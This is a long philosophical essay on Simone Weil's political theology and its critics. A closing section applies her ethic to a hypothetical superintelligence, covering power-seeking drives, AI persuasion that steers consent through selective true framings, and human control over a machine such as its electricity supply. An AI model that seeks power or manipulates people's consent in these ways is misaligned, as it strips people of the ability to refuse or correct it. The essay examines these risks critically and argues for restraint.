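Weil's proposals for France are hard to reconcile with this. In *On the Abolition of All Political Parties*, another of the London texts, she argues that every party generates collective passion, puts pressure on the minds of its members, and has its own unlimited growth as its real aim. The third charge applies the Athenian claim to parties. She says a party would expel any member of parliament who promised to forget it whenever he examined a public question and to consider only justice and the common good. So she would have candidates stand as individuals and let members of parliament group together or separate according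 to their views on each issue. People who shared ideas could gather loosely around a journal, but she would make it a criminal offence for such a circle to become an organisation.

In *The Need for Roots* she also proposes special courts for falsehood in print. Anyone could bring an avoidable error before them. The usual penalty would be a public reprimand, with prison for repeat offences in proven bad faith. The courts would also supervise the radio and the daily papers, which could report news but not campaign, and judges could punish misleading omissions. Her example is the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who had written that the greatest thinkers of antiquity never thought of condemning slavery. Aristotle mentions people who held that slavery was contrary to nature, so she would have brought Maritain before such a court for slandering a civilisation.

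There is a respectable defence of this. Weil argues that a worker who reads for an hour in the evening, after eight hours in a factory, needs protection because he can't go to a library to check what he reads. Good intentions don't excuse a signalman who wrecks a train, and she thought they shouldn't excuse journalists either. Propaganda also gets round consent, so a government that restrains it might be protecting the freedom of the governed. She wanted the courts to judge facts and leave opinions alone, and she demanded complete liberty for publications that explored ideas without telling readers what to do. Party discipline also weakens consent, since a deputy who votes as the whips instruct him has little say in what he votes for. In "Human Personality", Weil adds that the cry of someone in pain is faint and badly expressed, and that politicians competing for power hear it only as noise.

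The Irish politician and writer Conor Cruise O'Brien objected in The New York Review of Books that Weil's proposed France would have had no parties, no trade unions and no freedom of association, with a "rigid, primitive, and eccentric form of censorship" under which Maritain could be punished for a remark about Aristotle. He thought that in practice it would have resembled Vichy without the collaboration, and with de Gaulle in Pétain's place. He traced these faults to her horror of the word "we", which she believed put an end to thinking. Against her he cited Nadezhda Mandelstam, the widow of a poet who died in one of Stalin's camps. Mandelstam had seen too much false unanimity, but she still held that nobody properly becomes an "I" without belonging to some true "we".

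O'Brien is a little unfair about Maritain, whose punishment would have been a reprimand in the newspapers, with a chance to reply. But he is right about the judges who would issue it. Weil says they should receive a spiritual education more than a legal one, and learn to love truth. Chenavier (2023) quotes the complaint that she ruined political thought by bringing in mystical experience, which nobody can share or argue about, and rejects it as too convenient. The complaint is too convenient as a verdict on all her politics, since anyone can follow and test what she says about fear and prestige. But it does fit these judges, because a defendant can dispute a judge's reading of the law but has no way to dispute the judge's love of truth.

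"Are We Struggling for Justice?" raises a worse problem for the ban on parties. Weil explains there that the strong seek consent only from people who can get in their way. One voter can't obstruct a government, but a hundred thousand who have agreed to vote together can, and so can a union that is able to stop the trains. Such organisations certainly bully their members and pursue growth for its own sake, as she says, but they also give people who are weak individually the power to refuse. A government that dissolved them would leave its citizens unable to get in its way, and by her own argument it would soon stop seeking their consent.

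She did leave citizens one way to refuse consent. Her notes for a new constitution provide for a referendum every twenty years, in which the people would say whether public life was satisfactory, allowing for human imperfection. This is more than most constitutions offer. But she wanted severe penalties for propaganda during the debate beforehand, and someone would have to decide what counted as propaganda. A citizen who objected to the courts in the second year would have to wait eighteen years, with no lawful way to organise in the meantime.

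Weil wrote memoranda for officials who could ignore them, and mostly did, and she never claimed to be issuing orders. Her ethic also allows law, since people can consent to rules that bind them afterwards, including rules against lying in print. A court that could only correct errors, under a law that voters were free to organise against and repeal, would pass her test. The scheme she drew up fails it because it takes away people's means of refusing the consent that was supposed to make the scheme just.

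## 1947–2026: how readers attacked, defended and systematised the doctrine

Hardly anyone outside the Free French saw Weil's London memoranda during the war. After the war, most readers first encountered her through *Gravity and Grace*, published in 1947. *The Need for Roots* followed in 1949 and her 1934 essay on oppression in 1955, so readers knew her as a solitary religious thinker before they could read much of what she thought about factories and governments.

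### Thibon's decreation

Matheson points out that Weil used the word "decreation" only in her notebooks, briefly, and never explicitly defined it. Thibon made it a chapter title and opened the chapter with a passing note, which looks like a definition in that position. Most of the notes that follow concern God and a solitary "I", so a reader could easily mistake decreation for a finished doctrine of private asceticism.

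Ranilo Hermida's *Simone Weil: A Sense of God* (2003) still takes nearly all its quotations about decreation from Thibon's selection. Hermida does think a decreated person shows it by acknowledging that others exist, but in London Weil asked much more than this of people who give orders. Thibon is only partly to blame, because he also included chapters on manual work and on society as a "Great Beast", a phrase Weil took from Plato, though readers who wanted a mystic could skip these chapters.

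### Buber and Levinas

Another of Thibon's chapters, "Israel", gathers Weil's harshest remarks about the Hebrews. French readers had it from the start, but the 1952 English edition left it out, and it didn't reach English readers until 2002.

Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher who wrote *I and Thou*, answered Weil in "The Silent Question", a lecture from the early 1950s. He thought she did not know Judaism and had rejected a Christian picture of it. She disliked the collective "we" she found in Judaism, and she wanted to be rid of the "I" as well. Buber replied that Judaism also condemns the "I" of pride, but that love needs an "I", because without one nobody could say "I love you". He thought Weil found reality unbearable and wanted God to lead her out of it, whereas the God of Israel puts people in the middle of reality and expects them to face it.

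The charge of flight is unfair to Weil, who took a factory job and begged for a dangerous mission. His remark about love is harder to answer, because it rules out any version of decreation in which nobody remains to love. Only the more modest version survives, in which a person gives up the claim to be the centre.

Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher born in Lithuania, had been a prisoner of war while the Nazis and their collaborators murdered his parents and brothers. In "Simone Weil against the Bible" (1952), he accuses Weil of a double standard. She reads Greek and Indian myths as symbols and finds Christ foreshadowed in them, but she reads the Hebrew Bible as literal history wherever this makes Israel look worse. Her writing supports the charge, since she saw something like a sacrament in King Rama's killing of a low-caste man for his religious austerities, but idolatry in the killings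 ordered by the God of Israel.

Levinas does not defend those killings. He finds the extermination of the Canaanites the most indigestible passage in the Bible and says that Jews share Weil's revulsion at it. But he is struck that the people brought up on these books acquired a horror of bloodshed, while a gospel of non-violence did little to stop Christians from killing for two thousand years. Weil could answer that Jews learned this in spite of the passages. But the history still counts against her view that people who worship an almighty God will imitate him by dominating others.

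Her conduct sharpened the criticism. Mosaic's *Simone Weil's "Tormented Flirtation" with Catholicism and Her Shameful Silence* (2020) quotes the essayist Guaspari, who calls her "virtually silent about the Holocaust". He adds that when Vichy's laws kept her from a teaching post, she explained at length why she should not count as a Jew, rather than denouncing the laws. The letter in which she did so is at least partly a joke at the ministry's expense, since she pretends not to know what the word "Jew" means.

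A document Weil wrote in London in 1943 is worse. Commenting on a Resistance group's proposals for minorities, she agreed that the Jewish minority ought eventually to disappear, and suggested mixed marriages and a Christian upbringing for the children. The Allied governments had by then publicly condemned the murder of Europe's Jews. Her policy would have done to Jewish children what she condemned French schools for doing to Polynesian children, and she had already called uprooting other people a counterfeit of decreation.

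The doctrine of abdication does not depend on any of this. Weil argues for it from a good God and an indifferent world, without reference to Israel. Levinas himself came close to the same idea in *Totality and Infinity* (1961), where he writes of the infinite contracting to leave a place for a separate being, and he evidently saw no conflict with the Hebrew Bible. Weil's test for true religions can also be kept, as long as someone other than Weil applies it.

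Weil's use of the Hebrew God as her standard example of a false god has to go. Bustos Cruz says that she traced the idea of omnipotence to Jewish theology and thought Christians had inherited the mistake. He also notes that the Hebrew Bible calls God El Shaddai, which Greek translators rendered as *pantokrator*, "ruler of all", and Latin translators as *omnipotens*. Scholars are unsure what Shaddai originally meant, so some of the omnipotence that Weil blamed on the Hebrews may come from the Greek and Latin translations. Féret, whom Durand reviews, also has reservations about Weil's habit of blaming Israel along with Rome for political idolatry.

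### The absent God and the charge of Gnosticism

Susan Taubes, a young Hungarian-born philosopher in America, published "The Absent God" in 1955 and wrote her doctoral thesis on Weil. According to Jesson (2019), in *‘The question in each and every thing’*, the article was one of the first significant discussions of Weil in English, and it places her in relation to Nietzsche's "death of God". Taubes observes that atheism, once a charge against people who didn't care about God, has become a religious experience for some. They see a world from which God's presence and providence have vanished, and take its emptiness as his signature. She calls this a mystical atheism, with a theology of God's impotence and indifference.

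This description raises two difficulties. First, if every sign of God's absence is also a sign of God, nothing could count against him. That may not trouble Weil, who relied on what she took to be contact with God and not on evidence from the world. Second, in a sentence that Hermida quotes, Taubes writes that the uprootedness and hopelessness of people today reveal man "in his ultimate essence". But people built the factories and camps that did much of that uprooting. Treating the result as the human essence makes a political crime look like a fact about creation. Weil didn't draw that conclusion, since she spent her last months trying to stop the uprooting, but her notes about affliction make it easy to draw.

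Maurice Blanchot, a French novelist and critic, wrote about Weil at about the same time. Mattiussi (2007), in *Désigner l'impensable*, explains that Blanchot admired her more than almost any other religious writer because nobody had tried more rigorously to keep God at a distance, but objected that she undermined this effort by talking about the hidden God all the time. In his view, the name "God" fills the place she wanted to leave empty with everything theologians have ever put there.

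Mattiussi replies that Weil used God's name only to turn attention towards a God beyond anyone's grasp, and that she thought people would otherwise be left with a God they could conceive. This is a reasonable defence of using the name, since people can talk about someone without knowing who he is, as the London police did about Jack the Ripper in 1888. But Weil also tells her readers what God wants, what he gave up and why, and Blanchot could fairly ask how she knew.

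Other critics called her a Gnostic. The Gnostics were religious groups of the second and third centuries who mostly held that an ignorant or malicious lesser power had made the material world. They believed that some people carry a spark of the true God, who is a stranger to this world, and that knowing their origin frees them. Marcion, a Christian of the same period whom historians often discuss with the Gnostics, taught that the God of the Hebrew Bible was not the Father of Jesus.

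Bustos Cruz says the Gnostics, particularly Marcion, influenced Weil's view of the Hebrew God. In Marseille she discovered the Cathars, medieval heretics of southern France who believed in a good power and an evil one. She suspected that Rome had persecuted the Gnostics because it could not accept the idea of a God who draws back. Bustos Cruz thinks dualism tempted her but that she never accepted it, partly because she had read Spinoza and mainly because she believed in the Incarnation, since matter can't belong to God's enemy if God took a body.

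According to Matheson, the American political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain reads Weil as a world-denying Gnostic who rejected the body, above all the female body that bears children. Matheson replies that, for Weil, God withdraws because he loves the world and wants it to exist, not because matter is bad.

Weil's essay on the implicit love of God supports this reply. Jesson quotes her complaint that Christianity can hardly call itself catholic, meaning universal, "if the universe itself is left out". She compares people who feel like exiles on earth to Ulysses, whom sailors set down asleep on the shore of Ithaca. He wakes thinking he is in a strange country and longs for home, until Athena opens his eyes and he sees that he is already there. A Gnostic would instead want to escape the world. Jesson even hears an echo of Genesis, where God calls what he has made good, though this would have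 surprised Weil.

The charge of Gnosticism fails on the most important point, because in Weil's account a good God is responsible for the world and necessity deserves love. It is right on some smaller points. She believed in an uncreated part of the soul, and the note in which she regrets disturbing heaven and earth with her breathing sounds like contempt for the body. Her position also faces a difficulty that Gnosticism avoids. A Gnostic can say that the true God had nothing to do with a child's death from diphtheria, while Weil asks people to love the order of the world in which the child dies.

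### Did she take the idea from the Kabbalah?

Isaac Luria (1534–1572) taught a small circle of Jewish mystics at Safed in Galilee, and his pupils wrote down his teachings. His doctrine of tzimtzum is so close to Weil's that many readers have assumed a connection. My Jewish Learning's *God's Withdrawal* explains that before creation there is only the simple light of Ein Sof, the infinite God. When a will to create arises, Ein Sof gathers himself at the central point and then draws his light away from it equally on all sides, leaving an empty space where worlds can exist. He has to withdraw because creatures in God's full presence "would be overpowered by His majesty and swallowed up". Weil needs the same premise, which she expresses with the image of water evaporating in the sun.

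*Diminished Light?*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that Christoph Schulte's history of tzimtzum opens with five possible translations of the word, from "contraction" to "restraint". Not all of them suit Weil. A God who restrains himself resembles the God of her spring essay, who could command but doesn't, whereas a God who contracts has withdrawn.

The two accounts also end differently, since Luria's followers help God repair a broken creation while Weil asks creatures to hand back their separate existence. In Luria's account, a ray of divine light enters the empty space after the withdrawal, the vessels meant to hold it shatter, and human deeds help gather the scattered sparks. Schlemiel in Theory's *The Stranger, Uninvited* (2016) draws on Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, to stress that a trace of God stays behind and that God keeps approaching as well as withdrawing.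 Weil's God likewise goes on creating at every moment and returns as grace.

Fritts thinks Weil most likely took her picture of creation from Luria, but offers thin evidence. She cites a chapter by Kevin Hart about Blanchot's reading of Weil, and a remark by Anthony O'Hear that medieval Jews already had the notion of a God who absents himself. O'Hear says only that the idea isn't original to Weil, and Luria lived after the Middle Ages. Blanchot had his own interest in Luria, whose God he took as a model for the artist, but his interest in the resemblance isn't evidence that Weil had read Luria.

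Interpreters have also used Luria's vocabulary to explain Weil's doctrine. Sylvie Courtine-Denamy, whom Hermida quotes, explains it by saying that God left an empty space, and she adds the kabbalists' word for that space, *tehiru*. A reader could easily mistake the word for Weil's own.

Weil's known reading suggests a source other than Luria. She said she had read no mystics before her experience of Christ in 1938, and the ones Matheson finds in her later writings are all Christian, among them John of the Cross, Meister Eckhart and Marguerite Porete. She was already writing about God's withdrawal while she lived in Marseille, so she can't have got the idea from New York's libraries. Scholem's *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism*, which made Luria widely known outside Jewish circles, came out in English in Jerusalem in 1941, and a copy is unlikely to have reached her in Vichy France.

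Weil also had other ways to reach the idea. Her student dissertation contains the premise that unlimited power would leave room for nothing else. Hof and Matheson derive her account of creation from Paul's hymn about Christ emptying himself. Bustos Cruz derives it from her long disagreement with Thucydides and, because she knew little medieval theology, guesses that she met the problem of omnipotence in Descartes and Spinoza.

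Weil could still have heard of tzimtzum at second hand. Christian scholars had published kabbalistic texts in Latin in the seventeenth century, German philosophers had used them, and French books on the Kabbalah existed. But she was open about her sources and delighted in pointing out whatever resembled her own beliefs in Egypt, India or Greece. Her hostility to Judaism might explain why she would have kept quiet about this source, but that is an argument from silence and could be made for any source. Unless someone finds a note in which she mentions the doctrine, she most likely arrived at it independently. She held that any religion that has conceived of God's voluntary distance is true, so by her own test Luria's Judaism is a true religion.

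### The philosophers who rebuilt it

Miklós Vetö, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in France, published the first full reconstruction of the doctrine in 1971. He put decreation at the centre and treated Weil's notes as parts of one metaphysical system. In a sentence that Hermida quotes, Vetö says that God's love, not his power, overflows in creation, and that this overflow is "a veritable diminution". The creature responds to God's diminution by diminishing itself.

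Vetö's best contribution is to connect this with knowledge. Before I can accept that other people have as much right to exist as I do, I have to know that they exist and what they are. I can know this only if I set myself aside, since otherwise I see them as helps or hindrances to my plans. Seeing accurately and treating people justly therefore both depend on suspending one's own perspective. This explains why Weil could move so freely between geometry, school exercises and the parable of the Good Samaritan.

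The system is tidier than the notebooks, and it favours the harsher version of decreation. If perspective is the fault, a decreated person should have none. But Weil also wrote that God loves the view of creation he can have only from where she stands. A person with no perspective could not offer him that view.

Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, distrusted such systems. In *Simone Weil: "The Just Balance"* (1989), he asks what people do with a concept before he asks what it stands for. He thinks Weil's early philosophy went wrong by starting from a solitary mind, and improved when she started from the way people react to their surroundings, as when someone steps aside for a stranger. In his view, hesitating before another person is a large part of treating him as human, not a conclusion drawn from the belief that he is human.

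Winch reads Weil's religious language in the same spirit. When she calls an act of justice supernatural, he takes the word to describe how the act looks to someone who knows how people usually behave when nothing stops them, not to name an invisible cause that explains it. On this approach, the story of God's withdrawal gets its meaning from the lives of those who tell it and refrain from using their power, and nobody has to settle how infinite being makes room for finite things.

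Winch's reading is attractive because the claim about making room was the weakest part of Weil's argument. It also lets people without religion understand most of what she says about justice. But it removes more of her thought than Winch's calm manner suggests. She says in the New York notes that we forgive God for causing us to exist, and people can't forgive a way of looking at things. If the story of withdrawal is only a way of understanding human justice, it removes both the complaint that God should have saved the child and the God whom Weil thought she had met.

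Rowan Williams, later Archbishop of Canterbury, asked in "The Necessary Non-Existence of God" (1993) whether Weil leaves room for love between particular people, or between God and any one of them. Weil writes that God can love only himself, and that he loves us as a way of loving himself. Bodies, histories and attachments distinguish people from one another, but she often treats these as obstacles. Without them, it is hard to see what God could love in Peter that he couldn't love equally well in Paul. The same problem affects human compassion, since a helper with no place or history of her own would struggle to be anyone's neighbour.

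Weil's remark that each perfectly obedient creature is an irreplaceable form of God's presence is a partial answer, but it makes people valuable mainly for what God can see or do through them, much as a walker may treasure the view from one particular bench without caring about the bench. She comes closer to an adequate answer in her account of friendship, where one person wants another to remain free and doesn't want to turn her into anything. If God is the perfect friend, as she says, he should love people in that way too, which would make her statement that he can love only himself wrong.

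Lissa McCullough, in *The Religious Philosophy of Simone Weil* (2014), defends the coherence of Weil's thought without removing its contradictions. She describes a God who lets his hands be tied and ties them himself, because a world of finite, ordered things can't exist alongside unbounded freedom. She attributes the opposed statements about God in Weil's notebooks to the subject itself, not to haste.

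In an essay on Marxism written in London, Weil gave a rule for handling contradictions. She thought it illegitimate to couple two incompatible thoughts as though they were compatible, and allowed keeping both only after trying and failing, with every resource of the intellect, to eliminate one. "God exists" and "God does not exist" meet this test fairly easily because, she explains, nothing real resembles what she can conceive when she says the word "God". The test rules out holding both that God could command and that he cannot, since treating his abdication as something like a promise removes most of the conflict. Her readers should probably accept fewer contradictions than she left them.

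### Abdication as a political idea

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argued in 1922 that the main concepts of the modern state are theological concepts in secular form. His sovereign is whoever can suspend the law in an emergency, much as God suspends the laws of nature in a miracle. Weil thought this common idea of miracles was impious, so a ruler who suspends the law can't claim to resemble her God. Several political readers have drawn on her work for similar reasons.

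Giorgio Agamben wrote his university thesis on Simone Weil's political thought in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of her conscience as "the most lucid of our times". He shares her suspicion that law sorts people more than it protects them. Roberto Esposito, another Italian philosopher, develops this idea in *Third Person* (2007). He argues that when lawyers and philosophers make the "person" the bearer of rights, they divide each human being into a part that owns and a body that it owns, and can then decide that some human beings are hardly persons. He therefore follows Weil in looking for the sacred in the impersonal.

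The history of her own decade supports only half of this. Officials did classify people as less than persons, but they did it by taking away their legal standing, and a Jewish shopkeeper in Paris in 1941 would have been safer with more legal personality.

Esposito also borrows from Weil the "impolitical", by which he means a view of politics from its limits. Someone who takes this view denies that any power can embody the good, but doesn't withdraw from politics or propose a purer kind. Durand says that Féret adopts the term and treats abdication as the idea that connects all of Weil's work. Féret grants that abdication enters her writings slightly later than decreation, but holds that it is just as fundamental and explains more about the self and about action.

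Her proposal changes how decreation looks, because if the creature's renunciation resembles an abdication, it doesn't require self-destruction. People recognise their limits and accept that they live among others. They still act, but they do only what is necessary and treat abstention as a check on force. This reading avoids the puzzle of a self that must exist to abolish itself, because a king survives his abdication. It also fits the London writings, in which Weil cares much more about how officials use power than about whether they have an "I".

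Féret's reading suits the powerful better than the weak, who have little to abdicate. Weil's comparison of the soul to a gas applies to the weak too, since an angry clerk with no authority over anyone can still go home and shout at his children. A withdrawal from above also doesn't free anyone by itself. No authority stood over Athens and Melos in 416 BC, and the Athenians did as they pleased. Durand calls the end of Féret's argument a "definitive renunciation of the use of force". This is faithful to Weil as a hope but not as a policy, since she gave up her pacifism in 1939 and later worked for the Free French, who were fighting a war.

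Bustos Cruz (2026) gives Thucydides the central place in Weil's thought that Vetö gave decreation. He thinks Weil at first fully accepted the Athenians' claim at Melos and then, between 1940 and 1943, used her objections to it to rethink Christianity. He describes a war between theologies, in which the Athenians had forgotten older Greek images of a powerless god, such as Prometheus chained to his rock, and Hitler offered a new religion of force. The article opens with two quotations. In the first, from his second inaugural address, Donald Trump says God saved him to make America great again. In the second, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney repeats the Melian line about the strong and the weak at Davos in 2026.

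He calls her "the Melian" as a learned joke. Aristophanes calls Socrates "the Melian" in *The Clouds*, and an ancient commentator explains that he meant "atheist", after Diagoras of Melos, a notorious unbeliever. Weil wrote that one of two kinds of atheism purifies the idea of God. She is a Melian, then, because she refuses to believe in the gods of the Athenian envoys.

Bustos Cruz's thesis explains well why Weil copied out the same two sentences for so long. But "break" is too strong a word, because she never stopped believing what the Athenians said about human beings. Bustos Cruz also recognises that their remark was about many gods, who could dominate one another, and that it is not obvious how it applies to a single God with no rivals. Weil needed it to apply because she wanted one rule that both conquerors and theologians had got wrong.

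He goes further and says that, for Weil, every political question depends on an earlier theological one. The Melian dialogue is poor evidence for this. The Athenian envoys bring up the gods late, in reply to the Melians, when their troops are already on the island. Their theology was more an excuse than a motive. Nor does belief in an almighty God determine whether a ruler holds on to power. The emperor Charles V held that belief and ruled far more of the world than Athens did, yet he gave up his crowns in the 1550s and retired to a house beside a monastery. If everyone came to believe in Weil's God, conquerors would lose a good excuse, but her own account of the race for power suggests that most of them would keep conquering without it.

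## What the ethic would ask of a superintelligence

Weil wrote nothing about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in almost every field. She came closest in her 1934 essay on oppression, where she remarked that some machines had so much human method built into them that they seemed to think, while the workers who tended them behaved like automata. Readers have to infer what her ethic would require of a superintelligence from what she wrote about God, masters and governments.

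In her early essay on power, Weil argued that rulers can never stop seeking power, because no one man has more force than many others put together. A superintelligence might have that much force, and so be the one case her analysis ruled out. It would then face people roughly as Athens faced Melos, but with no rival like Sparta to worry about.

### Genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, from a "sovereign", which pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. An operator might tell a genie to end a drought, while a sovereign aiming to keep people healthy would decide for itself whether and how to end it. Bostrom thought the two differ less than they seem to, because a genie that understood what its master intended would need nearly as much judgement as a sovereign.

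A genie, meaning a superintelligence that simply carries out orders, would not satisfy Weil's ethic. The genie itself would command nobody, but its master would still command, through a slave that never tires or hesitates. With a genie, the Athenian generals could have taken Melos without persuading any oarsmen to row there.

A sovereign in Bostrom's sense doesn't have to rule anyone, because its aims could include leaving people free. Weil's ethic therefore favors neither a sovereign nor a genie. Its test is whether the stronger side seeks the consent of the weaker, and with a genie the stronger side includes whoever gives the orders.

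### What non-command would require

A superintelligence that imitated Weil's God would not take charge merely because it could. It might have a better argument for doing so than Athens had, since the Athenian envoys never claimed that they would govern Melos well, and a superintelligence might truthfully claim that it would govern a country well. Weil would have to answer that God knows more and means better than any machine, and still doesn't command. Readers who don't believe in her God can't use this argument, but they can use an everyday version of it. A financial adviser may know exactly what her client should do with his savings, but she still needs his permission to move the money.

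The machine would therefore have to ask for people's consent, and they would have to be able to refuse without being penalized elsewhere. If a family turns down the machine's school and then waits longer for a doctor, the machine has not really asked. Weil also observed that the strong seek consent only from people who can get in their way, and hardly anyone could get in the way of a superintelligence. Her remedy was the madness of love, which no engineer knows how to build into a machine. It would be safer for people to keep some means of obstructing the machine, such as control of its electricity. They would also need to keep up their skills, because a city with no water engineers left would lose its water supply if it voted to dismiss the machine that runs its waterworks.

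Consent means little if a superintelligence induces it. Such a system would have a great deal of what Weil called prestige. People who have seen it solve a famous mathematical problem may defer to it about their pensions, although the proof is evidence only of its ability in mathematics.

Persuasion is a more direct danger. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51 per cent. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A ban on false statements would stop some of this, but a machine that never lied could still select the facts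 most likely to move a particular listener.

Weil would also require the machine to help people, since it could meet all the demands so far by leaving everyone alone. If it learned what people need by counting their complaints, it would mostly hear from people who are good at complaining, so it would have to look for the others. It is doubtful that a machine could attend to them in Weil's sense, because it might describe someone's trouble perfectly without being conscious of it. This hardly matters to a hungry person, but it matters more to someone whom others have stopped seeing. The machine might help that person best by getting a neighbour to visit.

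Weil admired the impartiality of natural law, which suggests the last demand, that a superintelligence should prefer stable general rules to constant intervention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reached a similar view without theology in his 2009 essay "Free to Optimize". He thought it might be better to give people a world with improved rules, which they can understand and use to shape their own lives, than a world with a deity they can pray to.

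This demand has the weakest support in Weil's texts, because she describes general laws as God's way of acting and never recommends them to the Samaritan. A machine should also not copy the harshness of those laws, which spread diphtheria. An ambulance service combines general rules with attention reasonably well. It comes to anyone who calls, whatever they deserve, and its crew then look closely at the person in front of them.

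### A city of 100,000

An example with invented figures shows how following these demands could lead to more deaths. A dangerous infection reaches a city of 100,000 people, and a superintelligence has a treatment. If it treats everyone, by force where necessary, 100 people die. If it leaves the choice to them, 8,000 adults refuse, and families refuse on behalf of another 2,000 people who can't decide for themselves, mostly young children. Of these 10,000 untreated people, 600 die. The infection also keeps circulating, which raises deaths among the treated to 300, for a total of 900.

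| Group | People | Deaths if imposed | Deaths if voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who refuse | 8,000 | 8 | 480 |
| People who can't decide and whose families refuse | 2,000 | 2 | 120 |
| Everyone else, treated either way | 90,000 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 900 |

A benevolent ruler would impose the treatment and save 800 lives. The case for doing so is strong. Of those 800 people, 328 had not refused the treatment, and some of the others would have refused it because of a rumour and might be grateful a year later.

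A superintelligence that simply withdrew would keep the treatment to itself. It would command nobody, but at a death rate of 6 percent it would let 6,000 people die. Weil would condemn it as she condemned those who walked past the man by the roadside.

A power that followed Weil would offer the treatment to everyone, explain it truthfully and take it to people who couldn't reach a clinic, but it would not force it on the 8,000 adults. It could treat anyone unconscious or too young to decide, because treatment would let them decide for themselves later. The Samaritan likewise helped a man who was in no state to agree.

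Parents who object are refusing on behalf of their children. In 1944 the US Supreme Court ruled against a Jehovah's Witness whose nine-year-old ward had offered religious magazines for sale in the street. It said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. Weil doesn't discuss such cases. Someone would have to overrule the parents, and the machine should leave that to a court that answers to the city.

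The 210 extra deaths among people who took the treatment are harder to deal with. People who refuse it also expose their neighbours, who have not agreed to the risk. The machine could explain this and propose that those who refuse stay at home until the outbreak ends. Weil's ethic allows such a rule if the citizens adopt it, have their own officers enforce it, and can later repeal it. Since she did not require consent to each order, the rule could bind people who had voted against it.

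Suppose the rule prevents 140 of the 210 deaths, and a court lets doctors treat the 2,000. Then 642 people die, including 70 who did not refuse anything. That is still 542 more deaths than under the benevolent ruler.

Cities have tried milder pressure, such as a five-dollar fine on a pastor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak. The US Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1905. Weil thought that fear and money both spoil consent, so she might have objected. But if a five-dollar fine is enough to change someone's mind, respecting their refusal hardly justifies letting anyone die.

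Weil doesn't explain how to weigh lives against consent, so her ethic doesn't determine how many deaths would be too many. If the infection were about to kill nearly everyone, even she would have some reason to impose the treatment, because the dead can't consent. But the same reason applies to every adult who refuses treatment and dies, so without some limit the argument would turn her ethic back into benevolent rule.

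A better defence of accepting the 542 deaths is that the table covers only one epidemic. A power that can treat 8,000 adults against their will can do other things to them next year, and if its figures are wrong, nobody can stop it. The benevolent ruler does well here because the example assumes it is right. This defence is based on caution, but Weil would have left the 8,000 their choice even if she had been certain of every figure.

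### Where a machine differs from God

Weil's claim that God had to make room for creatures doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because people existed before it and its restraint would not bring anyone into being. The weaker version of her argument does apply, because if a machine ruled people in everything, they would still exist but would have little left to decide.

Even this version changes when it concerns a machine, because a machine should want neither the love nor the decreation that God wants from people. By Weil's standard, someone who gave up their judgement to a machine out of awe would be making an idol of it, however kindly it treated them.

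A machine also has makers who compete with each other. Weil's account of the race for power fits the companies that build AI quite well, since a company that holds back expects to lose to one that doesn't. The machine itself is part of nature, and Weil would hardly have expected it to receive grace, so by her account we should expect a superintelligence to command wherever it can.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew a similar conclusion from different premises in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that a system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help it reach the goal. A machine may lack the emptiness and hurt that drive people in Weil's account, so engineers might be able to train it to leave power unused without inner struggle. Weil would not have called this justice, because the machine would have renounced nothing. But its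 restraint could still protect the weak, just as the Melians would have survived if the Athenians had sailed home for reasons unrelated to justice.

A machine can also be mistaken, which gives it a reason for restraint that a perfect God doesn't have.

### A made thing and its master

A machine resembles Weil's creature more than her creator, because people make it and give it its purposes. Decreation may therefore suit it better than abdication. An engineer might want an AI system to serve its users much as Weil wanted to serve Christ, like a pencil in his hand.

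Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, proposes something like this in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wants highly capable systems that always work for people, stay "within limits", have little autonomy, and remain subordinate and controllable. A reply with the same title on the forum LessWrong objects that he is proposing to make "machine slaves".

The objection fails if a machine has no inner life, and nobody knows whether it could have one. If it has one, Weil's doctrine supports the objection, because a company that trained the self out of a machine without its consent would be causing something closer to affliction than to decreation.

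Perfect obedience also endangers people. Weil's creature makes itself transparent to God, but a transparent machine passes on the will of whoever instructs it. A government that wants to force people out of a district now needs drivers, clerks and police, some of whom may refuse. If machines obeyed every order, the government would no longer need those workers.

Weil advises human beings to silence their desires and then do what they feel sure of. Giving the machine the same advice would be no safer. It would be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, sure that it was right, and nobody could tell whether it had paid attention in the way Weil means.

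Weil's account of political obedience suggests something better, because it leaves room for conscientious refusal. A machine could obey those whom the law entitles to direct it, provided the people affected can change the law, and refuse any order to override someone's consent. It should do no more than refuse. Its refusal to help clear the district would leave the government no stronger than before, but it would begin to rule if it seized the ministry to prevent the clearance.

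This limit would sometimes leave a superintelligence standing by while people did terrible things. Weil went to one war and begged for a dangerous mission in another, so she would probably have found this hard to accept. The limit still seems right for a machine whose judgement nobody can check.

### Consent when one side can predict the answer

A choice can be free even when someone else predicts it. A woman may know that her husband will order the fish, and he still chooses it. The difficulty comes when the predictor also words the question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine can describe the city's treatment in a thousand ways, all of them true, and predicts that between 40 and 95 per cent of people would accept, depending on the description. If it picks the description that gets 95 per cent, everyone who accepts has heard the truth and could have said no, yet the machine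 has in effect decided the result.

Weil wanted a consent that even God could not guarantee, so her standard rules out what this machine does. Aquinas's view does not excuse it either, because in his account God causes free choices from within the will, while a machine acts on people from outside, as an advertiser does.

The machine could give up some of its advantage by letting a group of citizens, including some who oppose the treatment, write the description, and by answering their questions without calculating how each answer would affect the vote. Nobody could see this restraint the way they can see a general leave his troops in camp, so independent inspectors would have to be able to check what the machine had computed.

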